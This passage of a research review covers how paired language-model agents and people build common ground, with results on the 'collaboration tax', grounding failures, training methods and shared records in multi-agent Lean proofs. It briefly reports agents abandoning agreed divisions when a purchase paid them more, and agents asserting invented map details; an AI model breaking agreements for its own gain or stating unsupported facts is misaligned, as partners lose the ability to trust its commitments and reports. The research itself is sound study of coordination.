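| **Partner that inferred from silence** | 14.6% → 10.7% | 10.0% → 7.2% |

The partners' error rates hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted little to its partner. But it made fewer errors at the start than people made at the end, so it had less to gain from adapting, and good prediction was enough for it to cooperate well.

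All the strategies the researchers fitted treat the players as individuals who at most estimate each other's cards and tempo. None represents a tempo that both players think they have settled on together. People who improved may have been building common ground about how fast to play, or each may have been learning a partner's habits. Pairing people with each other and changing one player's tempo halfway through could help distinguish these explanations, especially if both players were told about the change but only some pairs knew that both had been told.

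## Pairs of language models that each hold half the information

The players in The Mind had to guess each other's cards because they could not talk. Two copies of a language model can tell each other what they know, so dividing a puzzle between them should reduce their performance very little. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Collaboration Tax*, using 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model can usually solve. They gave each of two copies half of the information and let them talk until they had an answer.

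### Measuring the tax

Most of the spatial puzzles involve finding a path, for example through a maze. The relational puzzles are about networks such as family trees, and the constraint puzzles involve finding an arrangement, such as a meeting schedule, that obeys certain rules. In a maze, each agent sees about half of the squares, with question marks in place of the rest. Neither half is enough to solve the puzzle, but the two together show the whole maze.

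In the solo condition, one agent receives the whole puzzle, answers it and reviews its answer once. In the pair condition, two copies of the same model exchange messages until one ends the conversation or they reach 50 exchanges. A language model then extracts the final answer from the transcript, and an ordinary program scores it from 0 to 1, with partial credit. For mazes, the program tries 16 ways of numbering the squares, so a pair is not penalized for counting rows from the bottom. Sun and colleagues ran every puzzle 50 times in each condition with each of eleven models.

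The collaboration tax is the difference between the two average scores:

tax = solo score − pair score.

On the spatial puzzles, the models averaged 0.748 alone and 0.426 in pairs, a drop of 0.322, or about 43 percent.

Some of that loss might come from having to combine two partial views, which would be hard even for one agent. Sun and colleagues checked this by giving a single agent both halves without merging them.

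| | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spatial** | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| **Relational** | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| **Constraint** | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

Having to fit the halves together lowered a single agent's score by at most 0.05. The remaining 80 to 86 percent of the loss appeared only when a second agent was involved. This comparison is a better control than most of the studies of trained agents had, because it changes who holds the information but not the information itself.

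All eleven models lost the largest share of their score on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles. They may have lost more on spatial puzzles than on family tree puzzles because one wrong step ruins the rest of a path, while a wrong answer about a family tree affects only that answer. This doesn't explain why they lost the least on constraint puzzles, since mistakes also spread through a schedule.

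Stronger models lost less of their solo score when working in pairs. The weakest lost about half, while GPT-5 fell from 0.994 to 0.932. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. Sun and colleagues describe the loss as falling steadily as capability rises, but they rank the models in their chart by the loss itself rather than by a separate measure of strength. This makes the order of the models in the middle less informative, though the contrast between the weakest and strongest is clear.

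### Four ways for a conversation to fail

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations without suggesting any categories. They sorted the descriptions into 16 clusters by similarity, then grouped the clusters into four stages modelled on Clark and Brennan's account of grounding. A second language model gave every conversation a yes or no on each stage.

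Four human experts independently judged 100 of the conversations. The table uses kappa values to show how closely the experts agreed with one another and how closely the automatic judge agreed with the majority of the experts. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Stage | What passes | Among experts | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support** | Every claim traces back to what either agent was given | 0.40 | 0.71 |
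| **Questions** | At least one agent asks the other for a specific fact | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| **Combined picture** | A message sets out facts from both halves before the decisive claim | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| **Recomputation** | The agent that receives the answer works it out again | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The experts agreed least about unsupported claims, because finding every invented detail in a long transcript is hard.

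Sun and colleagues give an example of each failure:

- **Support.** One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the walls on a street map but swapped their rows and columns. Its partner never questioned the list, and the pair planned a route around walls that did not exist.
- **Questions.** Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle and never asked for one. They got one of twelve entries right.
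- **Combined picture.** Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a single step through a maze and then declared it finished, without ever putting their maps together.
- **Recomputation.** In another maze, a copy of the same model drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square and ended the conversation before its partner could check it.

Two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of the four stages. Conversations without a combined picture also tended to lack recomputation, since an agent has little to check when a proposal contains almost nothing. But the judge found all four stages in 13 percent of failures.

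Sun and colleagues call only the first stage "grounding", which is narrower than Clark and Brennan's use of the word. An agent that misreads its own map has made an individual mistake. The mistake becomes a failure of grounding in the usual sense when the partner accepts the resulting claim and neither agent checks it.

### What the instructions recovered

If these failures cause the loss, instructions that prevent them should reduce it. Sun and colleagues gave the agents four instructions: cite a source for every numerical claim, ask a specific question in the second message, write out what both halves contain before proposing an answer, and have the other agent show its own working before either ends the conversation. Replying "I agree" did not count as showing working. The researchers also tested every combination of three of the four instructions.

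The table shows the percentage of the tax that the instructions recovered. The last column includes the margin of a 95 percent confidence interval. The margins for individual puzzle types are mostly wider, up to 38 points either way.

| | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All four instructions** | 27.1 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 38.3 ± 14.1 |
| **Without citing sources** | 37.3 | −2.4 | 45.6 | 27.7 ± 15.1 |
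| **Without the question** | 12.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 18.4 ± 13.4 |
| **Without the combined picture** | 30.3 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 36.3 ± 13.5 |
| **Without recomputation** | 2.3 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 9.9 ± 13.4 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a different stage matters most for each type of puzzle: recomputation for spatial puzzles, citing sources for relational ones and asking questions for constraint ones. Leaving out that stage did produce the lowest figure for each type, but leaving out recomputation lowered the figures for relational and constraint puzzles almost as much. With margins of error this wide, the data fit a simpler account in which recomputation matters for all three types.

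The most surprising finding is that removing the instruction to write out the combined picture barely changed the overall result. The combined picture is the closest thing in the experiment to an explicit representation of common ground, and its absence was the best single predictor of the tax in ordinary conversations. Perhaps agents that had to cite sources and show their working wrote most of it out anyway. Or perhaps successful pairs write a combined picture, but it isn't why they succeed. Counting how many pairs still wrote one without the instruction would help to decide between these explanations.

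There are other reasons for caution about the 38 percent. The pairs averaged only 0.402 before the instructions, compared with about 0.62 for all eleven models, which suggests that Sun and colleagues tested the instructions mainly on weaker models. They report an average gain of 0.079 in their main results but a gain of 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439, in a later check on conversation length. In that check, agents with the instructions also took fewer turns but wrote 43 percent more text. Writing more gives a language model more room to work through a problem, so some of the benefit may come from the extra text rather than from sharing. An equally long instruction to work carefully, with no mention of the partner, would have been a useful control.

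### Agreeing on how to describe a maze

The design builds on *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which used a single kind of puzzle. That study tested 32 models on mazes of six by six squares, each model both alone and paired with a copy of itself. The two agents in a pair had to agree on every move. A pair's score was the proportion of the shortest route it covered, so a pair that started eight steps from the goal and ended two steps away scored (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

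Almost every model did worse in a pair than alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes on its own, but two copies working together scored 0.39 and completed only 1 percent of them. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, and the program that read the answers caused their few failures. A model's strength did not fully explain its score in a pair, since Grok-3 scored 0.41 with a copy of itself while the smaller Grok-3-mini scored 0.90.

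In one conversation, two copies of Grok-3 appeared to have common ground that they lacked. The first agent gave each position as row, then column, without saying so, and the second read the numbers as column, then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents seemed to agree on both, and neither had a reason to suspect that they disagreed about almost everything in between.

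Strong models tended to prevent this. OpenAI's o3 typically opened by setting a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but did not propose a way of naming positions. Davidson and colleagues scored conversations on whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them, and how early they did so. Across 53 pairings of models, this score correlated with success at 0.69. They controlled for model strength and maze difficulty, but they warn against causal conclusions because an unmeasured difference between models could produce the same pattern.

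Their relay experiment is stronger evidence. They had o3 write the opening message, then replaced o3 with a copy of the weaker model it was talking to. That one message substantially improved the weaker models' results, although o3 had seen only half of the maze and could not have solved it. Bringing o3 in later helped less, possibly because it tends to copy the style of whatever conversation it joins. However, the opening message both set up a common way of describing the maze and gave the partner an accurate account of half of it. Testing a message that contained only the coordinate system would show how much of the improvement came from having a common way to describe the maze.

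Letting the stronger model speak first does not always help either. With GPT-4.1-mini as its partner, o3 scored 0.77 when it spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. But when Sun and colleagues paired GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the pair scored 0.706 when GPT-5 spoke first and 0.756 when it spoke second.

Davidson and colleagues also told the agents, whether they worked in pairs or alone, that the game was timed and that they should hurry. Haste may do more harm in a conversation, where the obvious way to save time is to skip the checking.

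### Which failures decide the outcome?

An agent can also fail because it ignores what happens after it acts. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on four tasks in which the two agents saw different things or could do different things. The pairs succeeded in 60.5 percent of 400 conversations overall. They succeeded 80 percent of the time at finding the differences between two scenes, 73 percent at filling in a grid together, 55 percent at guiding a partner across a map, and 34 percent at describing abstract figures so that the partner could put them in order.

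GPT-4o then listed the errors in every conversation, successful or not, and a clustering program sorted the 1,621 errors by similarity.

| | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| **Coordination:** failing to check progress | 34.7% |
| **Coordination:** vague or redundant messages | 17.4% |
| **Adaptation:** ignoring feedback | 21.2% |
| **Adaptation:** losing track of what they had tried | 15.1% |
| **Perception:** misreading images or layouts | 11.6% |

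Ignored feedback distinguished failed conversations from successful ones best, appearing in 78.5 percent of failures and 21.5 percent of successes. One pair, told that two of its four figures were wrong, tried a different answer and then resubmitted the original. Vague messages, which Hernandez and Wilson classify as failures of grounding, differed less between the groups, appearing in 62.7 percent of failures and 42.1 percent of successes. The most common error, failing to check progress, appeared more often in successful conversations (89.3 percent) than in unsuccessful ones (70.3 percent).

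Part of this difference may come from the length of the conversations. Successful pairs stopped as soon as they finished, while unsuccessful pairs continued for all 30 turns and so had more chances to ignore feedback. PARLEY also lacks a solo condition, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from having a partner. GPT-4o might describe abstract figures badly for any listener.

Hernandez and Wilson added instructions aimed at all the types of error, and success rose to 70.5 percent in 200 new conversations. The rise was statistically significant overall but not in any single task. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the instructions covered communication but also good individual habits, such as questioning assumptions and changing a strategy that had failed twice. The improvement is therefore not evidence for grounding specifically.

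### Agreements that the agents do not keep

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested what happens when each agent can see everything its partner knows. Two agents shared a supply of resources, such as wood and stone, which they used to complete their own projects. Each could send up to five messages per round to explain what it needed, and then both chose their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything. The study used only games that every model had solved alone with all the information.

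In 720 four-round games played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, talking raised pairs' joint reward from 18.0 to 63.2 percent of the best possible when their interests conflicted most, and from 56.8 to 87.2 percent when their interests were fully compatible. Pairs that could talk and had fully compatible interests still found the best joint plan in only 70.2 percent of rounds.

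Yao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to four failures: missing or lost history with a partner, sticking to early proposals, splitting things equally when an unequal split would earn more, and losing track of who had agreed to take what. For one pairing (Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini), they then showed both agents full details of both sets of projects before the conversation.

| | Private projects | Projects visible to both |
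|---|---|---|
| **Share of the best joint reward** | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| **Rounds with the best joint plan** | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| **Rounds with a mistaken view of the partner** | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| **Rounds with an abandoned agreement** | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| **Poor plans repeated unchanged** | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Sharing the information almost eliminated mistakes about the partner and raised the reward, but the agents found the best plan no more often and broke nearly as many agreements. They also more often settled on an early plan and kept it. So besides knowing the same facts, a pair has to make a plan part of its common ground and act on it.

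In some games, an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new purchase from scratch without referring to its proposal. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a loss of common ground. In other games, an agent dropped the agreement when it found a purchase that would earn it more, which looks more like selfishness. Yao and colleagues accept that their study does not fully separate the two explanations. Sun and colleagues' puzzles avoid this problem because both agents have the same goal.

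### Does pooling information cost something in itself?

Splitting information between any two agents may make them perform worse, however well they communicate, because sending information takes effort and loses detail. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example. One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent on its own puts the chance of a match at 50 percent. The agents can find out whether the order was correct by telling each other the types, but not by exchanging their estimates.

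Exchanging only a preferred action can lose information in a similar way. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which agents that do this choose wrongly a quarter of the time, while agents that exchange exact probabilities choose correctly. In maze experiments with language models, though, asking for probabilities was often no better than asking for moves until the researchers corrected the models' over- or underconfidence.

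Chu and Shen also tested whether it helps for one agent to ask for information before the other sends it. One agent held a table of entries, and only its partner knew which entry mattered. With a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text), the agents answered correctly in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent had to send entries without being asked, and in all 100 when the partner asked first. When a more compact code let the whole table fit within the limit, asking first no longer helped.

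So pairs inevitably lose some performance when pooling information if their messages are too short or leave out the wrong things. Neither problem was unavoidable for Sun and colleagues' agents, which had up to 50 exchanges with no limit on length. One copy could have pasted its half of the maze into its first message, giving the other the same two halves as the single agent in the control condition, which scored 0.699 compared with the pairs' 0.426. The loss from pooling in these puzzles could therefore have been close to zero, and most of the gap came from how the agents talked. Making every pair begin by pasting their halves would show how much of the gap came from failing to share the facts and how much from failing to agree on an answer afterwards.

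None of these studies gave the same tasks to human pairs, so they don't show whether two people would do better. Hernandez and Wilson list success rates of 78 to 96 percent for people describing abstract figures, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4o, but the human rates come from older experiments with different rules.

### Stronger models

The tax also shrinks as models improve, as the results for GPT-5 show. This could be because stronger models are better at grounding, as o3's opening messages suggest, or because they make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose a pair has to handle ten messages correctly to succeed. Models that handle each message correctly 98 percent of the time will succeed 82 percent of the time, while models that do so 90 percent of the time will succeed only 35 percent of the time. A modest difference in general reliability can therefore produce a large difference in how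 often pairs succeed, even if neither model has any special skill at establishing common ground.

Most of the models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier. Besides GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. Much stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

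Two studies of newer models address nearly the same question. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents acting for different patients tried to get urgent appointments at a full clinic. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator that handled every caller, and varied whether the facts about a patient came in one call or several. The table shows how often both the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment.

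| | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6-sol, facts in one call** | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| **GPT-5.6-sol, facts scattered** | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| **Claude Opus 5, facts in one call** | 71.1% | 83.3% |
| **Claude Opus 5, facts scattered** | 70.2% | 84.6% |

Scattering the facts caused nearly all of the loss for GPT-5.6-sol but made little difference for Claude Opus 5. In 80 percent of the scattered cases that Claude's teams missed, at least one agent ended up with all the urgent facts, but the team still did not book the appointment. Instructions that included a strict rule about same-day booking raised the success of Claude's teams across both conditions from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. Paliskara and colleagues thus found that one strong model pooled facts poorly and another failed to act on them. Comparing only team and solo scores would not have distinguished these two problems.

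The newest study, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), scored each model only on tasks that it could complete alone with all the information. In a team where nothing went wrong, GPT-6 Astra completed 97.9 percent of those tasks, Gemini 4 Argon 96.8 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 96.7 percent. Working in such a team therefore lowered their success rates by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

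The models' performance fell further when a teammate caused difficulties. In one test, the teammate had the decisive fact but did not treat it as important, so the model had to ask for it. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 94 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 91 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 74 percent and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 20 percent. Asking the right question, the second of Sun and colleagues' stages, is therefore still a weakness in some recent models. Leading models did even worse when a teammate pressed for its own share and threatened to leave, reaching the best deal for the team only 14 percent of the time.

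Wu and colleagues used mixed teams with one scripted member, so their figures do not show how much performance two copies of a model lose when information is split between them. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Testing such models would also require harder puzzles, because GPT-5 lost very little on split 10-by-10 mazes.

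## Language models trained or equipped to keep track of common ground

Telling agents to ask questions and recheck answers recovered part of the performance that pairs lose by working together. Researchers have also tried more thorough remedies, either training models to make better use of what partners tell them or giving a team an explicit record of what it has established, so that no agent has to reconstruct it from the conversation.

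### Training a model to weigh advice

Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, studied groups that receive suggestions from an adviser. In one task, a logic puzzle, a group sees four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9 and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is U and 9, because a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 8 could.

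Suppose the group plans to turn over only U, and the adviser suggests adding the 8. A model that adopts any plausible suggestion will make the answer worse, but one that ignores all suggestions will also miss good advice, such as adding the 9.

Standard training does little to teach a model when to take a partner's advice. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the one that a judge preferred. The model treats the partner's advice as more text in the conversation, and can learn which replies usually follow such text without learning whether taking the advice helped. Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that policies trained in standard ways are generally not optimal when a partner's remarks can change what the model does, unless that influence is trivial or the reward already captures it perfectly.

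They conclude that standard training inclines models to ignore well-meant interventions. Their proof shows only that a model can misjudge an intervention, not that it will err by ignoring it. In their own card example, the model gives the intervention too much weight.

Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), adds a penalty to the training objective. The model learns to maximise

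E[Σₜ γᵗUₜ] − λ₁ D(π ‖ π_ref) − λ₂ D(π ‖ π_cf).

Uₜ is the task reward at turn t, and γ sets how much later rewards count. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The first penalty is standard and keeps the model's replies, π, close to those of a reference model. The second is new and compares π with π_cf, the replies the same model would give if it were also told in its prompt that the adviser's suggestion would definitely not help.

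Suppose the model adds the 8 with probability 0.6 after the suggestion, but with probability 0.1 when it also gets the warning. The divergence is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75.

With λ₂ at 0.2, the value that worked best in the card task, the model's penalty for this is 0.15. A model that had worked out its answer independently would give the same answer with or without the warning, so it would receive no penalty.

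The penalty is just as large for good suggestions as for bad ones, so only the task reward separates them. The model gains from following advice when doing so raises the task reward by more than the penalty. This is a strange way to stop a model from ignoring its partners, because the model can escape the penalty by ignoring all advice (or by ignoring the warning). At a penalty strength of 0.01, the model distinguished helpful from misleading suggestions poorly, and at 1.0 it put consistency ahead of the task.

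### What the training gained

In the second task, which is closer to ordinary teamwork, three participants use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. Their common ground is the set of propositions, out of 37 possible ones, that they all accept, such as "green is heavier than red" or "blue weighs 10 grams". Nath and Krishnaswamy multiply the size of this set by the share of its propositions that are correct.

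They trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and ran 100 dialogues per task, each 15 turns long, with GPT-4o as the adviser. In one condition the participants talked freely, and in the other they could only choose from a fixed list of beliefs or positions.

| | Weights, talking | Weights, no talking | Card accuracy, talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICR** | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 |
| **DPO** | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 |
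| **PPO** | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 |
| **Imitating GPT-4o** | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 |

ICR scored 47 percent higher than DPO in the weights task when the participants could talk. The small ICR model performed about as well as the much larger GPT-4o did when GPT-4o played both the group and the adviser.

The training rewarded correct answers but not agreement, so common ground grew as a by-product of better reasoning about advice. In preliminary tests, Nath and Krishnaswamy had found that rewarding consensus often made answers less correct. The method doesn't give the model a list of what the group has accepted; the researchers count the common ground themselves.

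ICR also had a higher reported common ground score than PPO in the card task (3.35 versus 2.94). But this score counts the new kinds of solution raised during the conversation. A group can raise a solution and then reject it, so the score measures the variety of ideas better than it measures agreement.

### Agreement on false propositions

The weights score has a different weakness in that it doesn't penalize agreement on false propositions. It multiplies the size of the common ground by the share that is correct, which gives the number of correct propositions. A group that agrees on 14 true propositions therefore scores 14 whether or not it also agrees on six false ones.

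In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, a related project that reports errors separately, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained the adviser instead of the group. The adviser looks for points on which one participant believes something and another sees evidence against it, then prompts the group to reconsider without supplying the answer. If a group with the cards A, D, 4 and 7 wants to turn over the 4, the adviser might ask whether that would reveal anything about vowels.

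To produce training data, GPT-4o wrote several possible prompts at each turn. A simulated group replied to each prompt and rated it from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated prompts became a training pair. However, a group may change advice when acting on it. For example, if the adviser recommends turning over the 7 card without mentioning that the 4 is unnecessary, the group may turn over the A, 7 and 4.

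In the conference abstract *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) compared six ways of training the adviser. A separate copy of GPT-4o played each participant. This is a better test of agreement than the partner-aware study, in which one model played the whole group and so decided when the participants agreed. The table shows results on the weights task for DPO and for FAAF, the researchers' own method for training advisers to give such prompts.

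| | Agreed propositions | Adjusted for correctness | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DPO, ordinary group** | 5.71 | 4.91 | 16.6% |
| **FAAF, ordinary group** | 5.14 | 4.58 | 7.1% |
| **DPO, group that alters advice** | 5.76 | 5.33 | 8.4% |
| **FAAF, group that alters advice** | 8.30 | 7.82 | 7.8% |

With an ordinary group, DPO produced the most agreement of all six methods and also the highest error rate. Its groups shared about 0.95 false propositions on average, compared with about 0.37 for FAAF. The adjusted score still ranks DPO first, so that score alone doesn't reveal the high error rate.

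FAAF did best when the prompt made the participants alter or resist the advice. Nath and colleagues suggest that friction can deepen agreement by making people clarify what they mean. This explanation is plausible, but the abstract gives no margins of error, and two of the six methods produced less agreement with that prompt.

In the card task, the amount of common ground predicted success poorly. Across all methods and both conditions, the common-ground score stayed between 0.178 and 0.210, while the stricter of two accuracy scores ranged from 0.283 to 0.526. The groups with the most common ground had an accuracy of only 0.369.

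### Keeping a record of what the team has accepted

The second remedy gives agents a record of their common ground. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes how such a record should work, drawing on Clark's account of joint action and on older dialogue systems. In this design, each agent keeps its beliefs and plans private, and a separate public record holds what the agents have established together. One agent's proposal enters the record through grounding, which requires the other agent to accept it first. Both can then rely on it when they plan.

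İnan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents arranging a meeting. One asks the other to schedule it for 2 PM, and the other confirms, but each has assumed its own time zone, and the zones differ. They recommend treating a clarifying question as an action like any other, which an agent should choose when it is too uncertain about what its partner means. If missing a meeting is 20 times as bad as asking a question that would prevent it, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 5 percent.

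In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a working system with a similar structure. Two agents cooperate in the video game Minecraft, each with information the other lacks. For example, agent A knows a customer wants a crafting table, but only B knows which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, and the finished table if A does.

1. A's language model writes a proposal that lists A's own steps and the steps it wants B to take after the handover.
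2. B's side checks the request. In tasks like this one, a fixed rule accepts it, rejects it or makes a counter-offer, such as asking A to make the table first. A's model then revises the proposal.
3. A program checks that both lists name the same item and quantity, and that neither agent would have to wait for the other in a circle. If the lists fit together, they become a commitment.
4. A now owes B the delivery. B owes the remaining work only after a program has confirmed that the planks are in B's inventory.
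5. When the work is over, a program checks whether the agents kept the commitment and, separately, whether they completed the original task as required.

The agents in Yao and colleagues' resource games sometimes accepted a deal and then replanned their purchases from scratch. GenCoord gives agents less opportunity to do this, because a program carries out the steps in the commitment.

### Commitments compared with free text

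Zhu and colleagues compared their compact code for writing the proposals with two alternatives, using a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. One put the same information into JSON, a common data format that labels every item. In the other, the agents discussed the work in free text. All three versions completed all 128 test tasks.

| | Tokens written | Bytes sent | Median time to agree |
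|---|---|---|---|
| **Compact code** | 78.6 | 76.3 | 2.27 s |
| **JSON** | 267.6 | 303.4 | 7.07 s |
| **Free text** | 265.8 | 1,061.1 | 7.13 s |

The compact code cut the time to reach a commitment by 68 percent. JSON was almost as slow as free text, so the compact code saved time because it was shorter, not because it was structured. With a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the compact code succeeded in all 768 trials and dialogue in 766. The average time to agree fell from 6.17 seconds with dialogue to 4.29 with the code.

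These results show that explicit commitments can add little overhead, but not that they improve cooperation, because the agents using free text also succeeded almost every time. Those agents also had to finish with a structured agreement, so every condition in the comparison included one.

Committing to several steps at once, rather than one stage at a time, raised the agents' success rate from 91.3 to 98.1 percent on types of task they had not met in training. It also reduced the number of decisions they made per task from 2.91 to 1.98.

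A record of what partners agreed to do can ensure that they do it, but not that the agreement is right. In one test, agent A received false feedback about who should do the crafting. The DeepSeek agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and kept every one. They delivered the right product to the right place, but the wrong agent had made it, so they completed none of the tasks as required. In another experiment, agents had to interpret written task descriptions. Of the 2,198 failures that occurred after the agents had formed a commitment, 2,181 came from carrying out the wrong assignment as agreed.

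The experiments all used two agents, reliable messages and unchanging worlds. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much extra work it would take to revise a long commitment after something unexpected happened.

### A shared record for a thousand agents

Much larger teams have used shared records to write mathematical proofs. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem by writing its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. After the company moved them to a platform with a shared map of the proof, they succeeded in 11 days.

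*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where every statement has a permanent entry, with a formal version and a description in ordinary language. An agent can prove a statement outright, or prove it by assuming some smaller statements, which then become open tasks for anyone. The platform accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it has no gaps and proves exactly the statement in the entry. Agents can look up which tasks are still open without asking the others what they are doing.

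The switch also made checking faster and earlier results easier to find, so the shared map may deserve only part of the credit.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a second run with simpler tools, in which one agent led and 999 helped. The agents kept their proofs in a shared code repository and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Database transactions let them all write to the database at once without corrupting one another's entries. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as in the first run.

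The second team's result shows that strong models can organise a very large project around a general-purpose record, with no researcher directing them. It doesn't show that the database is better than the map, because the second team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

### Is a shared file with an automatic checker enough?

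The Fermat runs suggest that agents may not need anything as elaborate as a theory of dialogue, because they can write their results in a shared file, let a program reject errors, and build on the rest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lends this some support. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

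İnan and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that conversation is part of planning because partners often discover what a goal means only by proposing, questioning and correcting. They claim that a system that tries to write every assumption into its message format in advance will use a lot of resources and fail in cases nobody foresaw. Their paper contains no experiments. GenCoord's compact messages count against the claim about resources, although Zhu and colleagues knew beforehand exactly what their agents might misunderstand.

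The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43 percent of proved statements faithful to their intended meaning. Prove2Me therefore has people approve the main statements of a project. An agent that has not seen the original statement translates the formal version back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. A speaker gets the same kind of evidence that she was understood when a listener repeats her instruction in his own words.

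Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the first run, reports that the agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof.

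The agents also did not all have the same view of the record. Minutes after the platform had marked the theorem as proved, one agent was still working from an earlier reading in which the last step was open. The agent decided to query the platform again, and the delay did no harm. Still, being able to look up an entry does not mean that every agent knows what it says, or knows that the others know.

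How much dialogue a team needs in addition to its record depends on which errors its checker can catch. A false lemma could waste the Fermat agents' time but could not make the final theorem false, because Lean checked every step leading to it. In GenCoord, the check on commitments missed the wrong assignments, and only a second check, which had the right answer, revealed them. Two agents arranging a meeting have no correct answer to check against. A shared calendar would show that both had accepted 2 PM, even if they meant different time zones. A time zone field would prevent that mistake, but if nobody thought to add one beforehand, one of the agents has to ask which time zone the other means.

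## People working with robots and language models

A person and a robot can misunderstand each other without noticing, just as the two agents with different time zones did. For example, if a person points at a button and names it but the robot's camera misses the gesture, neither may notice the mistake until the robot presses the wrong button. Early experiments on joint attention with robots tested whether people could catch such mistakes sooner if the robot showed what it was attending to.

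### Robots that look where people point

In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) asked people to teach a humanoid robot called Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons, check that it knew them, and have it switch them all on. The robot ran autonomously, so it sometimes missed a gesture or misheard a word.

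For some participants, Leonardo looked at whatever they pointed to, followed their faces with its gaze and shrugged when it didn't understand. For the others, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only in answer to a question. The researchers discarded three of the 21 recordings, leaving nine people in each group.

| | With gaze and shrugs | Without |
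|---|---|---|
| **Average time** | 101 s | 175 s |
| **Average time when there was at least one error** | 107 s | 246 s |
| **Average number of errors** | 3 | 6 |

The recordings suggest how Leonardo's gaze helped. People kept pointing until the robot looked at the right button, and lowered their hands when the robot looked back at them. If it was still looking at the red button when they wanted to name the blue one, they quickly named the red one instead.

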